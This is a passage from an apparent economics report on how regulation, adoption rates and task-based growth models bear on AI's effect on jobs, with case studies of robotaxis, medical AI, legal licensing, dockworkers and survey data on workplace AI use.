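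Other states have no such procedure. According to Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks* (2026), about half the country permits driverless cars, and in some of the other states the law doesn't mention them. Khalifeh (2026) reports in *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* that Tesla's Cybercabs carry passengers in Texas, California and Florida without a driver or a steering wheel, while those on New York's streets have both a driver and a steering wheel.

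New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed allowing commercial robotaxi pilots outside New York City but withdrew the plan in February 2026 (Bloomberg, *New York's Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion*, 2026). The city let an eight-car Waymo pilot expire on March 31 (Zipper, *Cities Like NYC Shouldn't Fall For Robotaxi Hype*, 2026). Waymo opened its Los Angeles service to everyone in November 2024. If it would have done the same in New York at about that time, New York's law has delayed it by roughly two years so far. The true delay is probably shorter, because New York's snow and denser traffic might have made Waymo start later there anyway.

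Arizona's experience suggests that the law wasn't the main obstacle to driverless taxis. Waymo began selling driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020, with little regulation to slow it down. Yet in April 2025 it was providing only 250,000 rides a week across all its cities, half of what it reported a year later, according to FutureSearch. In California, 36 companies have permits to test cars with a safety driver, down from a peak of 58, but only six have received permits to test without one, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. All of them faced the same rules, so most probably lacked the technology or the money.

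Self-driving technology still has gaps, and it may not be ready for freeways. On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways after its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones, which the agency called "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo claims 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), but a car can be safer on average and still fail badly in one situation. Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including three outside California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

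Driverless taxis have replaced few drivers, even where the law allows them. Recall filings covered 4,488 Waymo cars in November 2026. *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026) reports an estimate by the Service Employees International Union, which opposes driverless taxis, that each one replaces about four jobs. At that rate, the cars would replace about 18,000 jobs across 15 metropolitan areas. By comparison, one union in Massachusetts represents more than 70,000 app drivers.

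### Who has to win the argument

A Massachusetts union persuaded the governor's office to drop a provision that would have legalised driverless taxis, according to Wilkins's *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (2026). In Illinois, a bill for a small pilot was stuck in committee in November, while Waymo was using human-driven cars to map Chicago. By May, labour groups had blocked proposals in at least eight states, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026).

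In these states, the drivers only had to stop a bill. Opponents in California had a much harder task because the state had already decided to allow the cars. San Diego's taxi committee asked the Public Utilities Commission to refuse Waymo's expansion because drivers would lose their jobs. Staff replied that job losses were not a valid ground for protest because the review covered only Waymo's passenger safety plan. The effect of this objection can therefore depend on whether a state has already allowed driverless taxis.

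In April 2026, California adopted rules for driverless heavy trucks that require 500,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Ten trucks that each drive 100,000 miles a year could finish both phases in a year. The Teamsters union is suing the state over the rules, which it says could eventually eliminate about 400,000 jobs (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). A court order against the rules would delay the trucks much longer than the testing would.

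### Medical AI

American regulators approve medical AI far more often than insurers pay for it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,451 AI devices by the end of 2025, 1,104 of them in radiology, according to RT Medical's *Radiology Maintains Dominant Position in Medical AI*. As of mid-2024, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, had set payment for only about ten, according to trade reporting cited by IntuitionLabs. A hospital that buys a device without a set payment usually has to recover the cost itself, for example by having its radiologists read more scans.

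Payment for medical AI can lag behind approval even when no doctor has to read the image. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist. Medicare's national payment rate for this kind of test took effect in 2022, nearly four years later.

Most of the other devices only assist a doctor, who still signs the report. This requirement may not fully explain why radiologists have kept their jobs, since Europe has been more permissive and its hospitals still complain of having too few radiologists. In 2022, a Lithuanian company, Oxipit, received European approval for software that reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Radiologists' remaining tasks may also be hard to separate from reading scans. American hospitals have shortages too, partly because the population is ageing, according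 to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*.

AI can save a lot of work even where a person must sign off on the result. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI sorted mammograms by risk, and only the riskiest went to two radiologists instead of one. This cut the number of readings by 44 percent, although a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. So far, requiring a doctor to read every scan has probably caused little delay, because much of the available saving is possible under that rule. The rule would cause more delay if software could read the full range of scans alone.

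### Legal advice

American states forbid practising law without a licence, and many lawyers would count tailored legal advice from a chatbot as practising law. In January 2023, DoNotPay dropped a plan to have its AI advise a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. Its founder said state bar associations had threatened him with prosecution.

In England and Wales, conducting a court case requires authorisation, but anybody can sell general legal advice. In May 2025, the solicitors' regulator announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a firm whose AI helps small businesses recover unpaid debts through the courts. Its human solicitors remain responsible for the work.

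England restricts legal advice less than the United States does, but there is little sign that AI has taken over much more of the advice business there. This suggests that licensing isn't the main thing keeping American lawyers employed. Law was also the field where AI did worst in the tests by Mertens and colleagues, with usable answers to only about half of the written tasks. Before 2026, AI's limited ability was probably the main obstacle to automating legal work in both countries.

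Licensing also doesn't stop lawyers from using AI. It protects them from losing clients to AI, but firms can still use AI instead of junior lawyers to draft documents.

### Dockworkers

About 45,000 dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024 over pay and automation. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, then won a contract that runs until September 2030. It bans fully automated equipment and allows some semi-automated cranes with staffing guarantees.

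The union has probably delayed automation by less than the thirty years suggested by a comparison with Rotterdam, which has had an automated container terminal since 1993. The US West Coast is a better comparison. Its dockworkers belong to a different union, which accepted automation in its 2008 contract in return for other benefits. Since then, only a few terminals, all in Los Angeles and Long Beach, have automated their yards. An automated yard is expensive to build, and a terminal has to handle a lot of cargo for many years to recover the cost.

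Without the ban, some of the largest eastern terminals would probably have automated by now, but most might not have. The clause gives union members several years of certainty, which matters a lot to those close to retirement. Employers can challenge it again in 2030, at the risk of another strike.

### Riders and voters

Taxi customers seem to have only a weak preference for human drivers. In spring 2025, the price-comparison app Obi found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost about 30 percent more than an Uber, and people still chose Waymo. Some may have been paying for the novelty, or to avoid talking to a driver.

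People worried more about driverless cars taking jobs than about their safety in research from the University of California San Diego, reported by Axios. In that research, 85 percent said the cars would mean unemployment for ride-hailing and delivery drivers. Someone who worries about those jobs can enjoy riding in a driverless taxi and still vote for a politician who promises to keep driverless taxis out. Making the cars safer would do little to change that person's vote.

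Where customers want a person, as they might for a therapist or a funeral director, their preference affects how many jobs remain in the end more than how quickly the others are automated. If a tenth of the plumbing firm's competitors insisted on a human bookkeeper, the rest could still switch to software immediately.

### Does competition wear these barriers down?

A firm that can't use a cheaper machine may lose customers to one that can, and a state that bans the machine may lose investment. California's rules for driverless trucks came a year after the company Aurora began driverless freight deliveries in Texas. In January 2026, Utah started a pilot in which an AI system renews some routine prescriptions, with doctors reviewing only the early cases of each type. If the pilot goes well, other states will find it harder to argue that the practice is too dangerous.

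But competition between places is weak for local services. New Yorkers can't use Phoenix taxis for trips at home, so New York's taxi trade loses no business to them. Firms also don't always fight for fewer rules. Uber has sided with a union to slow driverless cars, and Sellers (2026), in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*, attributes this to Uber's rivalry with Waymo. Countries may not differ enough to put much pressure on one another. The typical country licenses about a quarter of its workforce, according to the Cato Institute's *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, which compared 44 countries.

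History also gives little reason to expect licences to disappear. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, traced the rules for more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. States seldom repealed a licence, and the share of American workers in occupations with licensing requirements rose from about 5 percent in 1950 to more than 20 percent. Occupations that faced more competition from immigrants were more likely to become licensed. Founding a state professional association raised the chance of regulation by more than 20 percentage points within five years.

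Competition from machines is different, but it gives workers the same reason to organise. App drivers have begun to organise in Massachusetts, and Illinois now also lets them form a union. AI could therefore lead to new legal barriers as well as weaken old ones.

This evidence gives no general figure for the delay in years. Carollo and colleagues cite many studies of how licensing affects wages, prices, quality and movement between jobs, but these studies don't measure how long it delays automation. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, argues that licences slow adjustment to AI mainly by keeping displaced workers out of growing occupations. That would make automation more painful for those workers without necessarily slowing it.

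New York's taxis are good evidence that regulation can be the main obstacle to automation. But in the medical, legal and port examples, places with looser rules haven't automated much more, which suggests that the machines' limitations or cost mattered more. Licensing also can't explain slow automation in the nearly four-fifths of American jobs that it doesn't cover, including bookkeeping. These comparisons come from years when AI was much weaker, though. As the machines improve, T and E move earlier while L may stay where it is, so rules that caused almost no delay in 2025 could cause decades of delay later.

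Such rules might still save few jobs. Suppose a new law allowed only licensed people to complete firms' tax forms, which take each firm's bookkeeper three hours a week, and software did the rest of the bookkeeper's work. One person working 40 hours a week could serve 13 firms. The occupation would last as long as the law did, but it would employ about one bookkeeper for every 13 it had before.

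## How fast is AI spreading, and what has it done to employment?

Most American jobs need no licence, so employers can use AI for them as soon as it seems worthwhile. About 60 percent of working-age Americans now use generative AI, the kind that produces text, code or pictures, but workers use it in only about 5 percent of their working hours. Most firms that use AI report no change in how many people they employ. The clearest losses are among freelance writers and workers in their early twenties, though economists disagree about how much of the young workers' losses AI caused.

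### People, hours and firms

The figures for people and hours come from a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who have asked Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI since August 2024. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* publishes the results. The figures for firms come from the US Census Bureau, which sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks.

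| Measure | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 60.8% | August 2026 |
| Workers who use it for their job | 40.5% | August 2026 |
| Work hours in which people use it | 5.3% | August 2026 |
| Work hours it saves | 2.1% | August 2026 |
| Firms that use AI in any business function | 25.0% | October 2026 |
| Firms that use AI to produce goods or services | About 10% | Autumn 2025 |

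The last row is the closest to the adoption date in the bookkeeping example and also the oldest. In November 2025, the Bureau stopped asking whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions" (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Reported use jumped from about 10 to about 18 percent (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*), though firms had not suddenly changed how they used AI.

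By the broader measure, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 25 percent a year later, according to Census Bureau figures collected in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In October 2026, a presidential order made the Bureau change the question again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The share hardly changed, going from 24.6 to 24.2 percent.

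Growth among workers has been less steady. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports that 45.2 percent of workers used generative AI in May 2026, for 6.3 percent of all work hours. By August both figures had fallen, and the share of workers was back to its November 2025 level. Summer holidays may explain part of the drop. According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the time workers saved also dipped in the third quarter of 2025, then rose from 1.7 to 2.1 percent of work hours over the following year.

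Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast how much people would use AI at work in 2030. If use grows at a constant rate until then, their overall forecast implies that people would use AI in about 4.8 percent of work hours in 2026, and their forecast for rapid progress implies about 6.5 percent. The measurements for May and August fall between the two, so they can't yet show which path the country is on.

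Measured by the share of people who use it, AI has spread much faster than earlier office technology. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that workers had taken up AI about as fast as they first took up the personal computer, and that people in general had taken it up faster than either the computer or the internet. AI has since spread faster than the computer at work too, reaching about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time. But computers reached that share in the early 1990s, before they had done much for American productivity.

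### Why the figures are so far apart

Suppose the plumbing firm's bookkeeper spends an hour a week writing invoices with a chatbot. The survey counts her as an AI user among both adults and workers, but only one of her 40 working hours counts as AI use in the measure of hours. Her firm would have answered "no" to the old Census question, because invoicing is not a service it sells. It would answer "yes" to the new one if the owner knew about the chatbot, but owners don't always know. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, finds some firms that haven't adopted AI but whose workers use it, and others that have adopted AI but whose workers don't use it for their tasks.

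The average worker who uses AI does so for about 13 percent of their working time, or five hours in a 40-hour week, based on dividing the share of work hours spent using AI by the share of workers who use it. In a survey of 38,375 adults, *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 9 percent of workers reported saving at least eight hours a week with AI, and that these workers accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

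The Census figure also counts every firm equally, whether it has two employees or 50,000. In the Bureau's paper, the share of firms using AI rises from 18 to 32 percent when larger employers are given more weight. By October 2026, about 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24 percent of those with fewer than 50.

Surveys of managers give much higher numbers. Late in 2025, one survey of executives implied that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. TechInformed, summarising a Federal Reserve note, lists possible reasons for such differences, including how questions are worded, how much use counts as adoption, and respondents who want to look modern. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives figures ranging from 55.9 percent of businesses in the payment records of the finance company Ramp to nearly nine in ten respondents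 in a McKinsey survey. Neither sample is representative of American business, and more than a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

Even in occupations where most people use AI, they use it for different tasks. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did with AI. More than 80 percent of occupations had at least a fifth of workers using AI, but fewer than 3 percent of tasks had at least half of workers using it, according to Equitable Growth's 2026 summary of the paper.

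Exposure scores predict this use only roughly. They predict that 61 percent of medical secretaries use AI, but only 16.8 percent do, perhaps because they handle private records. About half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use it, roughly double the predicted rate. People who had used AI for six months or more used it for more of their tasks, so hours of use will probably increase even if the number of users doesn't.

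### Automated and assisted use

The measures so far don't show whether AI replaces the worker's effort or adds to it. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, divides conversations into automated and assisted use. In the first report, from February 2025, 43 percent of conversations were automated and 57 percent assisted. By September 2025, the two were about equal on Claude's website, while 77 percent of use was automated among businesses that had built Claude into their own software.

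The 77 percent doesn't mean that businesses automate most of the work they give to AI. A firm that connects Claude to its software has usually picked a task that needs no conversation, and one such firm can send more requests than thousands of office workers. The Census Bureau counts each firm once and finds that 66 percent of firms using AI use it only to assist people.

Records of conversations are also a poor guide to whose work AI is doing, because the software that sorts them usually has no information about the user's job. Bick and colleagues note that more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing written material, although only 2.4 percent of workers are in an occupation that lists this task. A lawyer who asks for help with a contract may be put in the same category as an editor. When Bick and colleagues compared task shares from their own survey with those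 from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, no two of the four sources correlated above 0.4.

### What employers report

The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8 percent reported an increase and 2.6 percent a decrease. Two years later, when far more firms used AI, the figures were 2.3 and 2.0 percent. Tabarrok notes that the answers were similar for firms of every size, which matters because large job cuts at big firms could barely change these percentages.

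Job cuts were rare, but firms that used AI in more business functions and spent more on changing their operations were more likely to report them. Once the Bureau's researchers allowed for these differences, the number of tasks for which workers used AI was not significantly related to cuts. These are only correlations, but they fit the history of electricity, which had its large effects when owners rebuilt factories around the motor. A firm still needs a bookkeeper who uses AI to write invoices faster, but it may not need her once it connects AI to its bank, ledger and payroll.

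In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years, whereas employees expected AI to increase it by 0.5 percent.

So far, more managers have expected AI to cut jobs than have reported cuts. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) reports that 32 percent of respondents in 2025 thought AI would reduce their organisation's headcount within a year. In the 2026 survey, 14 percent said it had. For the coming year, 39 percent expect a reduction, 43 percent expect little or no change, and 10 percent expect an increase. If the same fraction of expected reductions happened, about 17 percent would report cuts in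 2027. The percentages don't show how many jobs each organisation cut, and the survey's respondents may differ from year to year.

Firms are better at predicting whether they will use AI. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to use it within six months, and just over 21 percent did, according to TechInformed's report on a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. A manager can plan to buy software, but may learn only by using it whether the firm can employ fewer people.

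### Danish workers and young Americans

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard asked about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, software developers and customer support workers, whether they used AI chatbots, and matched the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not, before and after ChatGPT appeared. Pay and hours changed by almost the same amount in both groups, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. Danish employers can dismiss people fairly easily, so strict labour law probably doesn't explain the result. The records ended in 2024, however, when AI could answer questions and draft text but could do little by itself.

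Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a much larger effect among 22- to 25-year-olds in American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), they sorted occupations by exposure to AI and compared how employment changed in the most and least exposed fifths. They also compared jobs within the same firm at the same time, so that a firm's general troubles would not be mistaken for an effect of AI. Employment of these young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 16 percent relative to the least exposed. An earlier version, with less recent data, reported a 13 percent fall. Older workers in exposed jobs saw no such decline.

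A relative fall of 16 percent can occur with a smaller absolute fall. If employment grew from 100 to 110 in the least exposed jobs and fell from 100 to 92.4 in the most exposed jobs, the relative fall would be 16 percent and the absolute fall 7.6 percent.

The main objection is timing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a later study by Frank and colleagues, which found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began to worsen in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. American interest rates began to rise at about the same time, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Comparing jobs within firms removes only part of this problem, since a firm short of money may stop hiring junior programmers but keep hiring warehouse staff. However, the gap between young workers in exposed and unexposed jobs widened mainly from mid-2024, long after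 rates began to rise. A mix of causes seems most likely.

Other studies measure unemployment, and their results seem to contradict the payroll data. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.94 points among the least exposed. But official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. If she takes a job in a café, she doesn't count as unemployed at all. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger examined 285,000 American firms and found that those adopting AI had reduced junior employment mainly by hiring fewer people. A drop in hiring would appear in payrolls first and might never appear in the occupation's unemployment rate.

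### Programmers, freelancers and call centres

Software developers show the split by age most clearly. By September 2025, US employment of developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20 percent below its 2022 peak, while employment of older developers was still growing. Because AI is unusually good at writing code, this may be an early example of what will happen in other office jobs. But developers also work in the industry that overhired the most, which may explain some of the decline.

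On the freelance platform Upwork, web development's share of all job posts fell by about 2 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to Chin and colleagues. Mobile development gained 2.3 points and software testing 0.6. These are shares, so total demand for programmers may have risen or fallen, but the changes suggest that clients still pay for programming and now want a different mix of it. Accounting and bookkeeping lost only 0.16 points and still made up 3.8 percent of posts.

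Content-writing postings on Upwork fell more than twice as fast as postings overall between early 2023 and early 2025. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent on online labour markets. A client who buys a product description is buying one finished piece of text, so they can replace the freelancer with AI without reorganising anything. Garicano and his co-authors would call this kind of work a weak bundle.

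Call centres are an intermediate case. In October 2026, the workforce data company Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. That is a decline of about 2 percent a year, compared with 6 percent for American telephone operators after 1950. In a study that Stanford HAI cites, support workers with an AI assistant resolved 14 to 15 percent more issues per hour. If every centre had made that gain and call volume had stayed the same, employment would have fallen by 12 or 13 percent.

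In the Philippines, by contrast, the industry association says that call centres and related outsourcing firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, as *The Straits Times* reported in November 2026. That total includes back-office work as well as telephone calls. Companies in rich countries may have moved some calls to the Philippines while giving others to chatbots, so AI may not explain all of the fall in rich countries, and growth in the Philippines doesn't show that AI has had no effect.

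### Amodei, McCrory, Brynjolfsson and Smith

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to how quickly employers will adopt capable AI and how many new jobs will appear. Dario Amodei expects fast adoption and doubts that new jobs will make up for the losses. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that he had softened this by May 2026, when he spoke of people doing the last tenth of their jobs, but suggested a month later that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

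Peter McCrory, who leads economic research at Anthropic, Amodei's company, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant impact from AI on the American labour market. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, and it had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. He noted that there is no occupation on the O\*NET list for which Claude handles every task, and he expected no noticeable rise in unemployment from AI over the following year.

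McCrory's evidence has two weaknesses. Comparisons based on unemployment can miss people who were never hired. He also identifies exposed occupations from conversations with Claude, and Bick and colleagues consider this method inaccurate. If the method puts some heavily affected occupations in the wrong group, the difference between the groups will look smaller than it is. McCrory and Amodei could both be right, because McCrory's forecast ends in mid-2027 and Amodei's longest deadline is May 2030. The data make the early part of Amodei's range less likely, but they are little help in judging the later part.

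Brynjolfsson thinks AI has already hurt young workers, but he is optimistic about output. American productivity grew by 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average rate of the previous decade, and he thinks this may be the start of the upward part of the productivity J-curve. However, one good year can have many causes, and large job cuts would also speed up growth in output per worker.

The economics writer Noah Smith argued in a 2024 essay, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, that people could keep well-paid work even if AI did everything better. His argument depends on computing power being limited. Suppose an hour of computing earns $500 when used to design drugs and $100 when used to keep books. Its owners will rent it to drug companies, and a plumbing firm will keep its $30-an-hour bookkeeper even though AI could do her job better. The argument fails for her if computing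 becomes so plentiful that firms can rent an hour of AI bookkeeping for less than $30. Smith is describing where the economy might eventually settle, so he could agree with Amodei about the next five years while disagreeing about the next thirty.

### How much the small effects can show

The small effects are evidence about AI that assists people. Workers now report that AI saves 2.1 percent of all work hours. If employers had cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved, the United States would have lost more than 3 million jobs, and unemployment would be above 6 percent if those people were still looking for work. Nothing like this has happened. Workers must have used most of the saved time to produce more or to have an easier day, or else found other jobs quickly.

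The evidence is much weaker for AI that works alone. Most of the growth in agents' time horizons has come since March 2025. The Danish records end before then, the payroll data end only six months later, and the Census Bureau's latest question about employment covers a period that ended in February 2026. In almost every business function, fewer than a tenth of organisations had deployed AI agents in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. These studies therefore mostly measure the effects of chatbots, and finding that chatbots cause few job losses doesn't show that agents will also cause few.

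Agents could also reduce employment for some time before the decline appeared in national figures. If a tenth of the people in an occupation leave each year and firms replace only half of them, the occupation shrinks by 5 percent a year without any dismissals. Applicants in their early twenties would notice first. The next evidence to watch is therefore junior hiring at firms that have rebuilt several functions around agents, compared with similar firms that have only given their staff a chatbot.

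## Would the last human tasks hold automation back for decades?

Even if AI agents improve until most firms rebuild their offices around them, people would still do some work, such as calming a confused patient at night, rewiring an old building or teaching a kindergarten class. Some economists think tasks like these could keep economic growth close to its historical rate for another fifty years. Some AI enthusiasts expect machines to do these tasks better than people by about 2030.

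The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti make the most detailed argument for a long wait. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) treats every task in the economy as a potential weak link, one that limits total output because the other tasks can't make up for it. O-ring theory applies a similar idea to the tasks within one job.

### Why one scarce task limits output

In their model, the economy's output Y depends on the quantity of every task. If all tasks are equally important and Yᵢ is the quantity of task i, then

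Y = (average of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks)^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative. A huge quantity of one task then adds almost nothing to the average, while a tiny quantity of another dominates it. Even unlimited amounts of every task but one would give limited output, so every task is essential. If σ were one or more, unlimited amounts of a single task would make output infinite.

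The arithmetic is easiest when σ is one half, because both exponents become −1. With n tasks,

Y = n ÷ (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Yₙ)

If ten workers each do a different task and produce one unit of it, output is 10 ÷ 10 = 1. If machines then do five of the tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, those five terms in the denominator fall to zero, and output becomes 10 ÷ 5 = 2. If the five displaced workers join the other five, each remaining task has two workers, and output is 10 ÷ (5 × ½) = 4. If machines do nine of the ten tasks, output is 10 if the displaced workers don't move to the last task and 100 if they all do.

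In general, if machines do a share β of the tasks at no cost, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − β))^(σ/(1−σ)) if none of the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and (1/(1 − β))^(1/(1−σ)) if they all do. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value of σ, which makes the gains much smaller.

| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0.5, workers stay put | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay put | σ = 0.3, workers move |
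|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

Most of the gain comes from people leaving the tasks that machines have taken over. In the model, occupations can therefore end even while some tasks still need people. If software did everything the plumbing firm's bookkeeper does, her occupation could end while growth was still limited by the lack of a machine that can teach kindergarten. She would contribute to the gain once she had retrained as a teacher, which the formula treats as instant.

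Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to AI, based on the share of the economy that each group of tasks makes up. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so if σ is 0.3, unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1 percent. They estimate that the cognitive work AI might do, meaning anything a person can do remotely on a computer, is about a third of GDP. Making all of it free would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

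That estimate assumes that displaced office workers do nothing. In this example, cognitive work accounts for half of all wages, so if everyone who did it moved into the remaining human tasks and was equally good at them, those tasks would have twice as many workers. By the same formula, with no new equipment, GDP would rise by about 48 percent. If σ is one half, the gain is 50 percent if no one moves and 100 percent if everyone does. These gains are large but happen only once, and further growth would have to come from the tasks that AI can't do.

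### When a machine takes over

In the model, either a person or a machine can do any task, and a firm chooses whichever is cheaper. Let w be the wage, r the cost of renting a machine, and ψℓ and ψk the amounts of the task that a person and a machine can do in the same time. The firm uses the machine when

r/ψk ≤ w/ψℓ

Suppose the bookkeeper earns $30 an hour and enters 60 receipts an hour, so each receipt costs the firm 50 cents. The software takes over when its cost falls to 50 cents per receipt. The firm saves nothing at the moment it switches. It saves money over the following years as the software gets cheaper, whereas the bookkeeper's speed would have stayed about the same.

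Jones and Tonetti argue that the main benefit of automation is that it moves work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. They estimate that in American private business since 1950, machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. At that pace, the machines' advantage doubles about every 19 years.

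The rule also explains how the hardest tasks might eventually be automated. As everything else becomes cheap and plentiful, wages rise, so even an expensive, clumsy machine becomes worth renting.

Firms in this model switch as soon as machines are good and cheap enough, with no delay from old buildings, licences, strikes or habits. The whole wait therefore comes before the feasibility date, and any delay in adoption would come on top of that.

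### Counting seventy years of automation

To test the model on the past, Jones and Tonetti estimated the share of tasks that machines did in each decade. They asked Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that writes reports from online sources, to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one. The list included only tasks that people already did at the start of the period, such as assembling an engine. By this count, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

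Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 but the machines they already used had kept improving. At least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Better machines for already automated tasks soon stop helping, because those tasks become so cheap that they hardly affect total costs. Growth has therefore depended on steadily automating new tasks.

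The figure falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and rises above 100 percent if σ is 0.5, which means that productivity would have fallen without automation. It depends even more on ChatGPT's answers, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If machines had taken over tasks at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, their minimum advantage over people would be 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6, and the calculation would no longer show that automation drove most growth. Nobody has a better count for the whole economy, but a language model's recall of what farms and factories did in 1957 is weak support for a forecast to 2075.

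### Two simulated futures

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop to the model, in which output pays for research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks in both production and research. They simulate two cases. In the first, machines improve at the rate they have in private business since 1950. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve at the rate they did in the computer industry between 1987 and 2017.

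| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' improvement relative to people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Economic growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite by around 2060 |

Infinite income is a sign that the equations no longer describe a real economy, but growth would be extraordinary well before then. Income also becomes infinite only if machines take over every task. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. In the slower simulation, growth looks the same for 75 years whether or not machines ever take over those last tasks.

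The draft with these figures dates from March 2026 and carries a warning that they may change. Some have changed in the slides for a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), where the faster simulation reaches 13 percent growth and the slower one reaches 2.6 percent, up from 2.5 in the draft.

Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for whether growth explodes. Let p be the yearly rate at which people improve at their tasks, x the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g the growth rate of total output. Then

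Φ ≈ (p + x/(1 − σ)) ÷ g

and growth explodes if Φ is above one. With the private business figures, Φ is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7) ÷ 3, or almost exactly one. With the computer industry's x of 4 percent, it is about two. Even then the explosion takes some forty years, because the economy has to work through the remaining weak links.

The slower future is thus very close to the boundary. If σ were 0.5 and the rest of the formula stayed the same, Φ would be (0.5 + 1.7/0.5) ÷ 3, or 1.3, and growth would eventually explode even if AI were no different from past machines. The explosion would probably take longer than in the computer simulation, because Φ would be lower.

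### Tasks that machines learn by watching

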